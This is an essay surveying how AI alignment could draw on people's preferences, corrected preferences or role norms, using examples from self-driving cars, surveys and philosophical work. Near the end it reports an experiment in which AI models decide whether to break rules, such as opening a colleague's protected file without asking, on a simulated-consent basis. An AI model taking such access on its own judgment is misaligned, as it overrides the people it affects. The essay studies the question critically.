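The most serious theoretical objection is that behavior alone cannot show what anybody wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward, which measures how good each result is, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions and must infer both parts from them.

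Suppose Marta always stops when a pedestrian is waiting to cross. She could either stop or drive past, and at least three explanations fit what she does.

| Reward for stopping | Reward for driving past | Her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Stops |
| −1 | +1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Stops |
| 0 | 0 | Stops whatever the reward | Stops |

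On the first explanation, the driver wants pedestrians to cross safely and acts sensibly. On the second, she wants to drive past them but always does the opposite of what she wants. On the third, she does not care. All three predict her behavior perfectly, but a machine that tried to serve her would act differently depending on which one it accepted. If it accepted the second and efficiently pursued what she supposedly wants, it would never let anyone cross.

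More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three explanations still fit equally well. The record of Marta's drive to work was also ambiguous, but seeing her in new situations could have shown whether she was responding to the children or the camera. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

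Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do, does little to rule out the second one, perverse as it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the reversed version is barely more complicated than the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the truth about a real person may be more complicated than the absurd alternatives. It has to include all her biases and how strong each one is, down to why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. An explanation on which she wants exactly what she does, or wants nothing, can leave all that out.

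### Assumptions about rationality, and speech as a choice

Russell replies, in the Future of Life Institute interview, that the reversed explanation makes the word "preference" meaningless. He imagines that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but reasoned so badly that he kept playing the best moves and celebrating by mistake. This is logically possible, but no sensible person would believe it. Anyone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. Russell therefore assumes what he calls minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can learn preferences from the obvious cases first and then move on to harder ones.

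Armstrong and Mindermann can accept most of this. They think people understand one another because they share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and they want researchers to find the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine understand people too. Russell calls the difference mainly one of emphasis. The two sides still disagree about how much a machine must rely on these assumptions.

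Minimal rationality is enough to rule out the reversed Marta. It does much less to explain Marta's speeding, because neither driving at the limit nor driving ten miles an hour over it is the obvious choice for somebody who wants to get home and wants nobody hurt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the method works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it can work for designing a city or setting good policies. When a machine is meant to do better than the people it learns from, its model of their mistakes determines which parts of their behavior it keeps. Christiano adds that data cannot supply that model, because the most accurate prediction of what people do includes their mistakes.

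Jeon and colleagues offer a way to bring in more evidence. They treat almost anything a person does toward a robot as a choice from a set of options, and use one formula for all of it:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, r(c) is the reward of the robot behavior that the option leads to, and the sum runs over every available option c′. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

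Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Similarly, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. The robot can therefore infer that she wants it to keep going and stay dry. The same kind of formula gives the probability of each signal, so a robot can multiply the probabilities to learn from instructions, demonstrations and corrections together. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons between two options became more useful later for fine-tuning.

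This weakens the contrast between asking people and watching them, because a survey answer becomes another choice. But the impossibility result still applies. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. If Marta stops for 88 pedestrians in 100, a β of 1 with a reward gap of 2 in favor of stopping fits her behavior, and so does a β of −1 with a gap of 2 against it. Jeon and colleagues avoid the second reading by assuming that people are approximately rational, which makes β positive. Similarly, if Marta says that she wants pedestrians to be safe, her words help only if we assume that she tends to say what she means.

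That assumption is safe enough in most conversations, and without it we couldn't understand anyone. It is harder to decide how large β should be for each kind of evidence. A high value for actions and a low one for words would make Marta's speeding outweigh her stated concern for safety, and the opposite values would reverse this. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of people can end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

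AI models already differ in how much weight they give to people's choices and to their instructions. Ellis and Huang also tested agents that saw both a person's choices and written instructions, when the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models.

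## The case for correcting preferences before using them

Marta may drive ten miles an hour over the limit because she believes that keeping up with traffic is safer. If she is wrong, her speed is poor evidence of how much danger she is willing to put other people in. Her answer to the pollster may also be poor evidence if she endorsed equal treatment without thinking of children. Some economists and philosophers therefore treat both words and behavior as evidence of what people would want if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. On this view, designers should correct the evidence before they use it to design a machine.

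The economist John Harsanyi makes a version of this case in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He wanted to define the good of society by what individuals prefer, so he needed a way to handle preferences that rest on mistakes. A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones their behavior shows, which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true* preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the right state of mind to choose rationally. Harsanyi thinks only true preferences should count in defining the good of society.

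Harsanyi also holds that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. If we say that Marta wants something that is bad for her, we can only mean that it conflicts with what she wants at a deeper level. But he would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences, because he thinks our moral obligations come from goodwill toward others. Excluding them seems right, but it doesn't correct a mistake, because a man can know every relevant fact and still want to hurt his neighbor.

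Better information may also fail to help people whose preferences have adapted to bad circumstances, a problem Li mentions. Someone who has lived for years beside a road too dangerous to cross may have stopped wanting to cross it without holding any false belief that could be corrected.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a superintelligent AI should aim for. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but would not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

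Coherent extrapolated volition extends this from one man and one fact to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

Each clause makes a different correction. The clause about knowing more covers cases like the diamond. The clause about being more the people we wish we were covers cases like Fred's plan to kill a man called Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but he is acting from hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together brings in the influence of other people, since nobody develops their moral views alone.

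Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation: how unpredictable it is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

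This describes a goal more than a method. Yudkowsky calls the three measures ad hoc, and it's hard to see how anyone could check a claim about what humanity would want after growing up further together. He is also much more cautious about extrapolation by people than by his imagined AI. He thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. The same caution applies to a developer who corrects survey answers today.

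### Correcting survey answers

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a way to correct preferences that researchers could try with ordinary surveys. They start with a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. They would like an AI to predict what he would decide without these handicaps. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to reconsider.

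To build such a system, they would ask people which features of a patient should and should not matter, have them choose between patients in cases where those features conflict, and fit a model to each person's choices. They would then correct the model for bias, ignorance and confusion.

They would correct for bias by removing the features that people themselves reject. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. A zip code can stand in for race or wealth, so they would also check whether the model treats otherwise similar black and white patients differently, and adjust it if it does.

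To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give participants different amounts of information and see whether their answers change. Suppose 1,000 people say whether a self-driving car should always protect its passengers first, and a random half read a page about injuries to pedestrians before answering. If 60% of those who read nothing say yes and 45% of the readers do, the page lowered support by about 15 points. A designer might then take 45% as the better estimate of what the public would think if it knew more, although a page about injuries to passengers could have raised support instead. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore prefer the informed answer only if the information is relevant and participants see it as relevant.

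Confusion is harder to detect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest showing people patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused them. But the feature may really matter more alongside the others, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all of these ideas. As evidence that information can change moral views, they cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar. They say it confirmed US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument, made in the 1970s, that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The Moral Machine provides weaker evidence about AI. Visitors who opened the written descriptions had stronger preferences, which may be because they knew more, but they may also have been more careful people to begin with.

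Inconsistent answers also make the data harder to collect. To save time, researchers often use active learning, in which a program picks each new question based on the person's earlier answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences shifted over time or whose answers were noisy. In some settings, active learning performed the same as or worse than asking questions at random. It remained workable when the instability was small and the model used to represent people's preferences was roughly the right kind.

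### Collective reflective equilibrium

A careful, well-informed judgment that nearly everyone shares can still be wrong. For this reason, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes correcting public opinion and then testing it against ethical theory. The proposal adapts the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. In the paper's version, the judgments come from the public.

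Researchers first discard public answers that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood, and check that the sample represents the population. Where feasible, citizens' juries then discuss the issue. Next, a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public compares the remaining judgments with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a judgment, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. The group drops any judgment that conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, however popular it is. The resulting policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

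Savulescu and colleagues apply this approach to crash decisions using three theories. The Kantian view, as they present it, forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Under utilitarianism, the right decision is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Under contractualism, the right rules are those people would choose if they did not know whether they would be, say, the passenger or the pedestrian.

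| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Young over old | Against | For | Plausibly for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Nondisabled over disabled | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Plausibly for, if the disability is very severe | Needs more evidence and deliberation |

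The limit on age comes partly from an earlier study in which 109 people decided whom to save in intensive care. Participants favored the infant who would live longer when two infants had very different life expectancies, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years versus 41. The number of lives saved mattered more to them. Given a choice between saving five people and saving one, 107 participants saved the five and two tossed a coin.

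Correcting preferences has its own problems, because people who agree that it is necessary can disagree about which evidence to correct and which to trust. Savulescu and colleagues would use people's behavior to correct their survey answers, while for Harsanyi the behavior itself needs correcting. Savulescu and colleagues point out that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Some of this gap may come from comparing different women, since those who would continue the pregnancy regardless have less reason to take the test. Even if the same women had changed their minds, that would not show which choice they would endorse on reflection.

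The approach has nonetheless moved beyond philosophy journals. According to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted on *The Experimental Philosophy Blog*, Savulescu co-leads a national research program in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and has AI as one of its four main topics.

### Ranking only what people choose consistently

The economists Bernheim and Rangel wanted to avoid guessing at anyone's true preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they look for the part of a person's choices that stays the same when the circumstances change. They call a circumstance an *ancillary condition* if it may affect the choice but should make no difference to how we evaluate the options, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. Their rule is

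x P* y if and only if y is never chosen when x is available

where P* means "is better than", and "never" covers every set of options and every condition that the analyst admits as a guide. They designed it to judge what is better for one person, but it also works for that person's views about policy.

Suppose Marta has to choose whether self-driving cars should treat everyone equally, spare children first or protect passengers first. She chooses once after reading the policies as written rules and once after seeing a drawing of a crash.

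| Policies on offer | Her choice after reading the rules | Her choice after seeing the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, children first | Equal treatment | Children first |
| Equal treatment, passengers first | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Children first, passengers first | Children first | Children first |
| All three | Equal treatment | Children first |

Marta never chooses "passengers first" when either of the other options is available, so the rule ranks both above it. She chooses equal treatment over "children first" in one condition and reverses this in the other, so the rule leaves those two unranked. A designer can rule out the car that protects its passengers first, but can't use Marta's choices to decide which of the other two to build.

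The analyst could get a complete ranking by discarding one of the conditions. Without the drawing, equal treatment comes first, and without the written rules, "children first" does. Adding conditions makes the ranking less complete. If Marta put passengers first, equal treatment second and children last whenever she imagined her own family in the car, no policy would rank above any other.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. They also prove that it draws as many distinctions as possible without overruling any choice the analyst accepts as evidence. These are advantages, but they don't help much when those choices conflict severely.

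The result therefore depends on which choices the analyst counts. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic because they look left, although they know that the cars come from the right, and this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence of such a mistake from psychology or neuroscience, or from the person's own statement that they had overlooked something. They are wary of following a person's most frequent choice, because the person may understand the options best under unusual conditions.

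### Combining surveys and behavior

Transport researchers have a way of using survey answers and behavior together, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa helped to develop. It assumes that people care about the same things to the same degree in both, but that one source may be noisier. For a choice between two options, the behavior model is the Bradley–Terry formula, with V as the value of an option. The survey model multiplies the gap in value by a scale, μ:

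P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V(a) − V(b))))

In the behavior model, V equals β · x + α · w, and in the survey model it equals β · x + γ · z. The list x contains features that matter in both, such as time and cost, and β contains their shared weights. The terms α · w and γ · z each appear in only one model, and they can account for a bias such as a general tendency to tell interviewers "I would take the train." The scale μ is below 1 if the survey is noisier than the behavior and above 1 if it is less noisy. The computer searches for the values of β, α, γ and μ that make the full set of observed choices and survey answers most probable.

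Marta's choices on the road imply a weight of 1 for each minute saved and −3 for passing a school. Suppose her survey answers imply 0.5 and −1.5. Both weights are half as large, so a μ of 0.5 accounts for the difference. She would take a route that is two minutes faster 88% of the time on the road and 73% of the time in the survey, although she weighs time against passing a school the same way in both. If the survey gave 0.5 and −4 instead, no value of μ would make the two agree, because she would be treating the school as equal to three minutes of driving on the road and eight in the survey.

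In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada used the method for a Japanese rail operator that wanted to put better cars on more of its trains. Records of past trips could not show how many new passengers this would attract, so they also asked bus and car travelers what they would do. The combined model predicted that raising the number of upgraded trains from 4 to 13 a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year and lift rail's share of travel from 73.5% to 77.4%.

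The study also shows what can go wrong. Business travelers' actual trips implied that they would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour. Their survey answers implied about 400 yen, and the combined model gave 560. All three estimates are imprecise, but the fit statistics that Morikawa and colleagues report suggest that the gap is more than noise, since separate weights fit the two sources significantly better than shared ones (likelihood-ratio test, p ≈ 0.003). That test assumes that several answers from one traveler are independent. The usual way of estimating the model makes the same assumption, which *Combining RP and SP data* criticizes.

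The method can correct for different amounts of noise and for some biases that affect only one source. It can also separate features that always go together in real life, such as longer trips and higher fares, because a survey can vary them independently. It cannot correct a prejudice that people show in both their answers and their behavior. When the two sources really conflict, it produces a compromise that depends on how much data each source supplies and how informative the data are, not on which source is morally better. This mattered less to Morikawa and colleagues, who wanted to forecast what travelers would do, than it would to somebody choosing a value target.

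### Who decides what counts as an error

All these methods need somebody to decide which influences on a judgment are mistakes, and that person may put in their own values. For example, participants in the intensive care study preferred to save nondisabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues note that people who regard disability as a mere difference will see prejudice here and may want to screen it out before deliberation starts. People who regard some disabilities as real disadvantages will want to keep at least part of the preference. Facts can narrow the disagreement, since disabled people often report being highly satisfied with their lives, and others, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. But two people could accept these findings and still disagree about whether quality of life should affect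 who gets saved.

Even the preference for calm judgment is open to dispute. Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet interfered. Others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Similarly, Marta's sympathy for the child in the drawing might have distorted her judgment, or it might have made her notice something the written rule left out.

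Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they correct preferences by people's own standards. Most people criticize others for judging out of ignorance, confusion or bias, so they already accept that these are errors. This is convincing for race and gender, which nearly all of their participants ruled out. It is less convincing for a patient's criminal record or number of children. Participants were divided on these, and people who agree that bias is bad can still disagree about whether considering them is biased.

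Yudkowsky's answer is to let the correction procedure be rewritten or shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes favor it, so a mistake by the programmers need not be permanent. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that responsible designers would not directly impress their own values on an AI. But he concedes in the 2004 essay that programmers choose the starting point. If one team counted only living people's wishes and another also counted those of future generations, the revisions might not lead both teams to the same procedure.

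Savulescu and colleagues spread the power more widely by using several theories and leaving the final decision to democratic politics. Experts still decide which theories count as reasonable. A referendum would avoid that, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu object in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that it often gives only a coarse result and misses the reasons behind people's votes.

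Bernheim and Rangel ask only that analysts say openly which choices they have discarded and why, so that anyone who disagrees can put those choices back and see what changes. This makes the analyst's values visible but doesn't remove them. Their approach also leaves some options unranked, which is a problem for a self-driving car that has to choose between them.

Uncorrected data also reflects the designer's values. A team that uses raw survey answers has still chosen the wording, and a team that trains a model on raw ratings has decided to treat the raters' liking for long answers as a real preference. The easiest corrections to defend are those that people accept when someone explains them. Fred will ask for box B as soon as he learns where the diamond is. Researchers could likewise show Marta the evidence on speed and crashes, or her two answers about children side by side, and ask her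 again. If she understands all of it and still wants to spare the child, a designer who overrules her is disagreeing with her rather than correcting a mistake, and he needs a moral argument for his view.

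## The case for norms and reasons instead of preferences

A designer needs a moral argument whether he overrules Marta or obeys her. She wants the car to spare the child, but it doesn't follow that the car should. Gabriel (2020) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, that nobody can work out what a machine ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people may be mistaken. Those who take this view treat preferences, raw or corrected, as evidence at most. They want the value target to be norms that people can defend to one another with reasons.

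### Six possible targets

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, compares six things an AI system could follow.

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior suggests I prefer | My behavior includes addictions, and shows little about rare events such as emergencies |
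| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt somebody |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or my society sees it | People disagree about values, and about who should choose them |

Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, partly because values can include the other options. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An AI system that applied it would follow its user's instructions unless they would lead it to harm others. Values can also cover things that nobody's wishes or interests include, such as the worth of the natural world.

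He looks for a fair way for people who will go on disagreeing about morality to choose principles. He doesn't think developers should look for the one true morality and program it in, because even if somebody found it, they could not prove it to everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would force one group's doctrine on the rest.

### What a ranking leaves out

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects preferences of any kind as the target of alignment. Its argument begins with options that people cannot rank. A woman may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country that offers her security but no political freedom. She may find neither option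 better, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, a $500 moving allowance would be enough to make her choose to move, but she is still undecided when offered one.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent her situation. If half the people in her position stay and half leave, the formula gives a utility gap of ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, so the options count as equally good. An assistant that relied on this could advise her to emigrate because of the $500. Such cases may be common. Li cites two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

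Preferences can also adapt to injustice, as they did for the person who stopped wanting to cross a dangerous road. Gabriel, who quotes the economist Amartya Sen on this, warns that an AI system could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Suppose an AI planner allocates pedestrian crossings according to how much residents say they want them. A district that has never had any may ask for fewer than a district that is used to them, and the planner would widen the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that correcting for missing information does not solve this problem.

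The third problem is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Two people might both want a car to spare a child over a man of 30, one because the child has more life ahead and the other because adults can watch for traffic and children can't. If the car instead had to hit either the man of 30 or a man of 70 with dementia, the first person would spare the younger man and the second would spare the older one. A developer could collect more cases to tell the two reasons apart, much as a designer could find out whether Marta was avoiding the school or the speed camera. That would improve the predictions, but it would not show whether either reason is good.

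### Duties that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. Suppose Marta has taken a strong sedative and asks a medical chatbot whether she can drive home, hoping to hear yes. A good doctor would say no, and the duty to say so does not come from Marta's wishes. A better-informed Marta would probably want the truth, but the doctor also has a reason to protect other people on the road, which would remain even if Marta didn't care about them.

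Pooled preferences can hide differences between roles. Li notes that nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speak up for them, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept the same broad principles, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. A model trained on the average of their ratings might do neither job well.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already train models on role norms, although they call them preferences. They usually ask raters which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would enjoy. Each rating is therefore an attempt to apply a standard, and the majority can apply it wrongly. If most raters fail to notice that a joke demeans a minority, the joke will be rated harmless on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore sometimes give more weight to the people affected.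 Similarly, even if most users said they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, copyright holders might still deserve a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good human assistant as a model for general-purpose AI assistants. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, and leaves hard choices to that person while helping them understand the options. It respects their values, doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. This ideal is still vague, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the details. A behavior specification such as Anthropic's constitution can fill in many of them. Existing roles also need scrutiny, since an industry's settled norms can serve its customers badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, including people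 who never use it.

### The German rule on crash victims

For self-driving cars, the obvious role norms are the rules of the road, but they give little guidance on whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, published 20 guidelines. *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarizes the main ones. Under the guidelines, automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do, and protecting human life always has top priority. If an accident is unavoidable, "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is impermissible.

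According to the law firm Hunton, the commission's chair named human dignity and self-determination among the requirements behind the guidelines. Gabriel's account of rights helps explain why such a rule would not change with public opinion. He describes a right as a claim that an individual holds against a group and that the group's combined wishes do not defeat. Suppose the share of people who want cars to spare the young rose from 75 to 90 percent. A designer who followed surveys would then have a stronger reason to program cars that way, but if an eighty-year-old has a right to equal protection, she would still hold it against the whole 90 percent.

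The commission reported the year before the Moral Machine results came out, and those results did not change the rule. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above other interests, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

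Since then, the debate has been about how to justify the rule and whether it is enough. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book Hölzer reviews, start much closer to public opinion than the commission did. They compare the public's preferences with the main moral theories, as Savulescu and colleagues do, and use human rights to break ties. They find that the theories disagree about whether age should count, and that the public does too when a survey offers equal treatment as an option. They therefore appeal to the human right to equality and conclude that age should not count. Hölzer finds the proposal compelling but doubts that human rights add a separate moral reason here, since Kantian ethics already forbids such distinctions. He also notes that a tie-breaker can rule out some policies and still leave more than one to choose from.

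Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, points out that today's cars cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or status, so they could hardly choose victims by those traits. But their sensors have more trouble detecting small people, so a car that never considers age might still hit children more often. To correct this, engineers have to label groups of people in the training data and check how well the car detects each group. An engineer who knew only that the car must not consider age might delete those labels, but she would keep them if she knew that the rule was meant to protect people equally.

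He would also avoid most choices between victims by making cars brake instead of swerving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already allows swerving only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no other collision and doesn't force another car to slow down more sharply than it can manage. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default until cars can predict the results of swerving well enough. This seems sensible, though a car that brakes too late still hits whoever is in front of it.

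### Norms as stand-ins for an agreement

A commission is one source of norms. Contractualists look instead to what the affected people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this idea into a design for AI systems. (Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan are among the coauthors, so the three papers are not independent.) One way they formalize the ideal agreement is as the arrangement x with the highest product of gains:

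N(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Each Δu is how much one person gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., and a man wants to hold a New Year's Eve party. If it ends at midnight, he gains 4 points and his two neighbors, who are invited, gain 2 and 1. If it ends at 3 a.m., he gains 9, one neighbor gains 2, and the other gains nothing. Adding the gains would favor 3 a.m., by 11 to 7, but multiplying them favors midnight, by 8 to 0, because the product is zero whenever someone gains nothing.

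Working this out for every decision would take too long. Levine and colleagues would therefore have an AI system choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it requires. In ordinary cases it would follow a rule such as the noise ban, which they see as a quick approximation of what people would agree to. When a case is unusual or the stakes are high, it would simulate a negotiation.

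They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach the colleague. In half of the cases, a negotiation would also lead to following the rule. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most text. Models told to pick a method first fell in between, usually negotiating only in the hard cases.

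A model's answer counted as "right" if it matched the one Levine and colleagues had written using the contractualist standard. The experiment is good evidence that models can reason this way when told to. It does not show that real colleagues would consent, and someone whose files an AI agent has opened may not accept a simulation as a substitute for being asked.

### Eliciting values in a specific situation

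Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people about their values instead of which answer they preferred. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

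An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked participants what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder," the interviewer could ask about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card," a short list of things worth attending to for their own sake. One participant wanted to help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life. Another wanted to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. These aims came from opposite sides of the abortion debate, but a chatbot could pursue both.

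Next, participants read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. Whenever a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the old value to the new one, which produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. To find the wisest value for a situation, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that point to them. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gets some credit for both judgments.

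The process took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% of participants felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Among people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy." As more judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that people with relevant experience can gain influence without anyone choosing experts beforehand, though the evidence comes from only one value on one question.

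The stories are the weakest part. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants were given a case for one side before they voted. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants the same move in reverse would help measure this effect. The researchers also had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants were approving a set of values, not a chatbot's behavior.

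### Whether preferences still choose the norms

People can vote on a norm without it being just whatever enough of them prefer. Participants in this trial voted, and so did the legislators who passed the German Act. Jurors' votes also decide a verdict, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste, because each juror has to judge whether the evidence proves guilt. A juror who votes to convict because he wants to go home has done something wrong. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can use preferences as evidence about values without making preferences the target of alignment.

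The reply works less well for Levine and colleagues, who acknowledge in a footnote that they define mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare. Their method gives each person something like a veto, but it still depends on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward a stricter test, under which designers should be able to justify a norm to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. An eighty-year-old could reject a rule that puts her in more danger because of her age, and a child's parents might answer that their child has more life to lose. Savulescu and colleagues thought contractualism might well favor the young when the age gap is large, which would contradict the German rule. Requiring reasons can exclude malice and ignorance here, but people would still disagree about what is reasonable.

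Gabriel proposes settling the remaining disagreements by a fair procedure, and he considers three. Developers could use principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. These have wide support when they forbid harm, but less when they require people to help. Developers could also ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects such people to want safety and human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. Finally, people could vote and deliberate, which brings back the problems of adding up opinions. Somebody must still choose among these procedures, and people will disagree about that choice too.

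### Whether experts end up in charge

The public did not elect the German commission's 14 members, whom Traffic Technology Today describes as scientists and experts in ethics, law and technology. But the members published their rule for anyone to criticize, and it became law only through the legislature. Voters can replace legislators who keep a bad rule, but they cannot replace the staff of a company that writes one for its own product.

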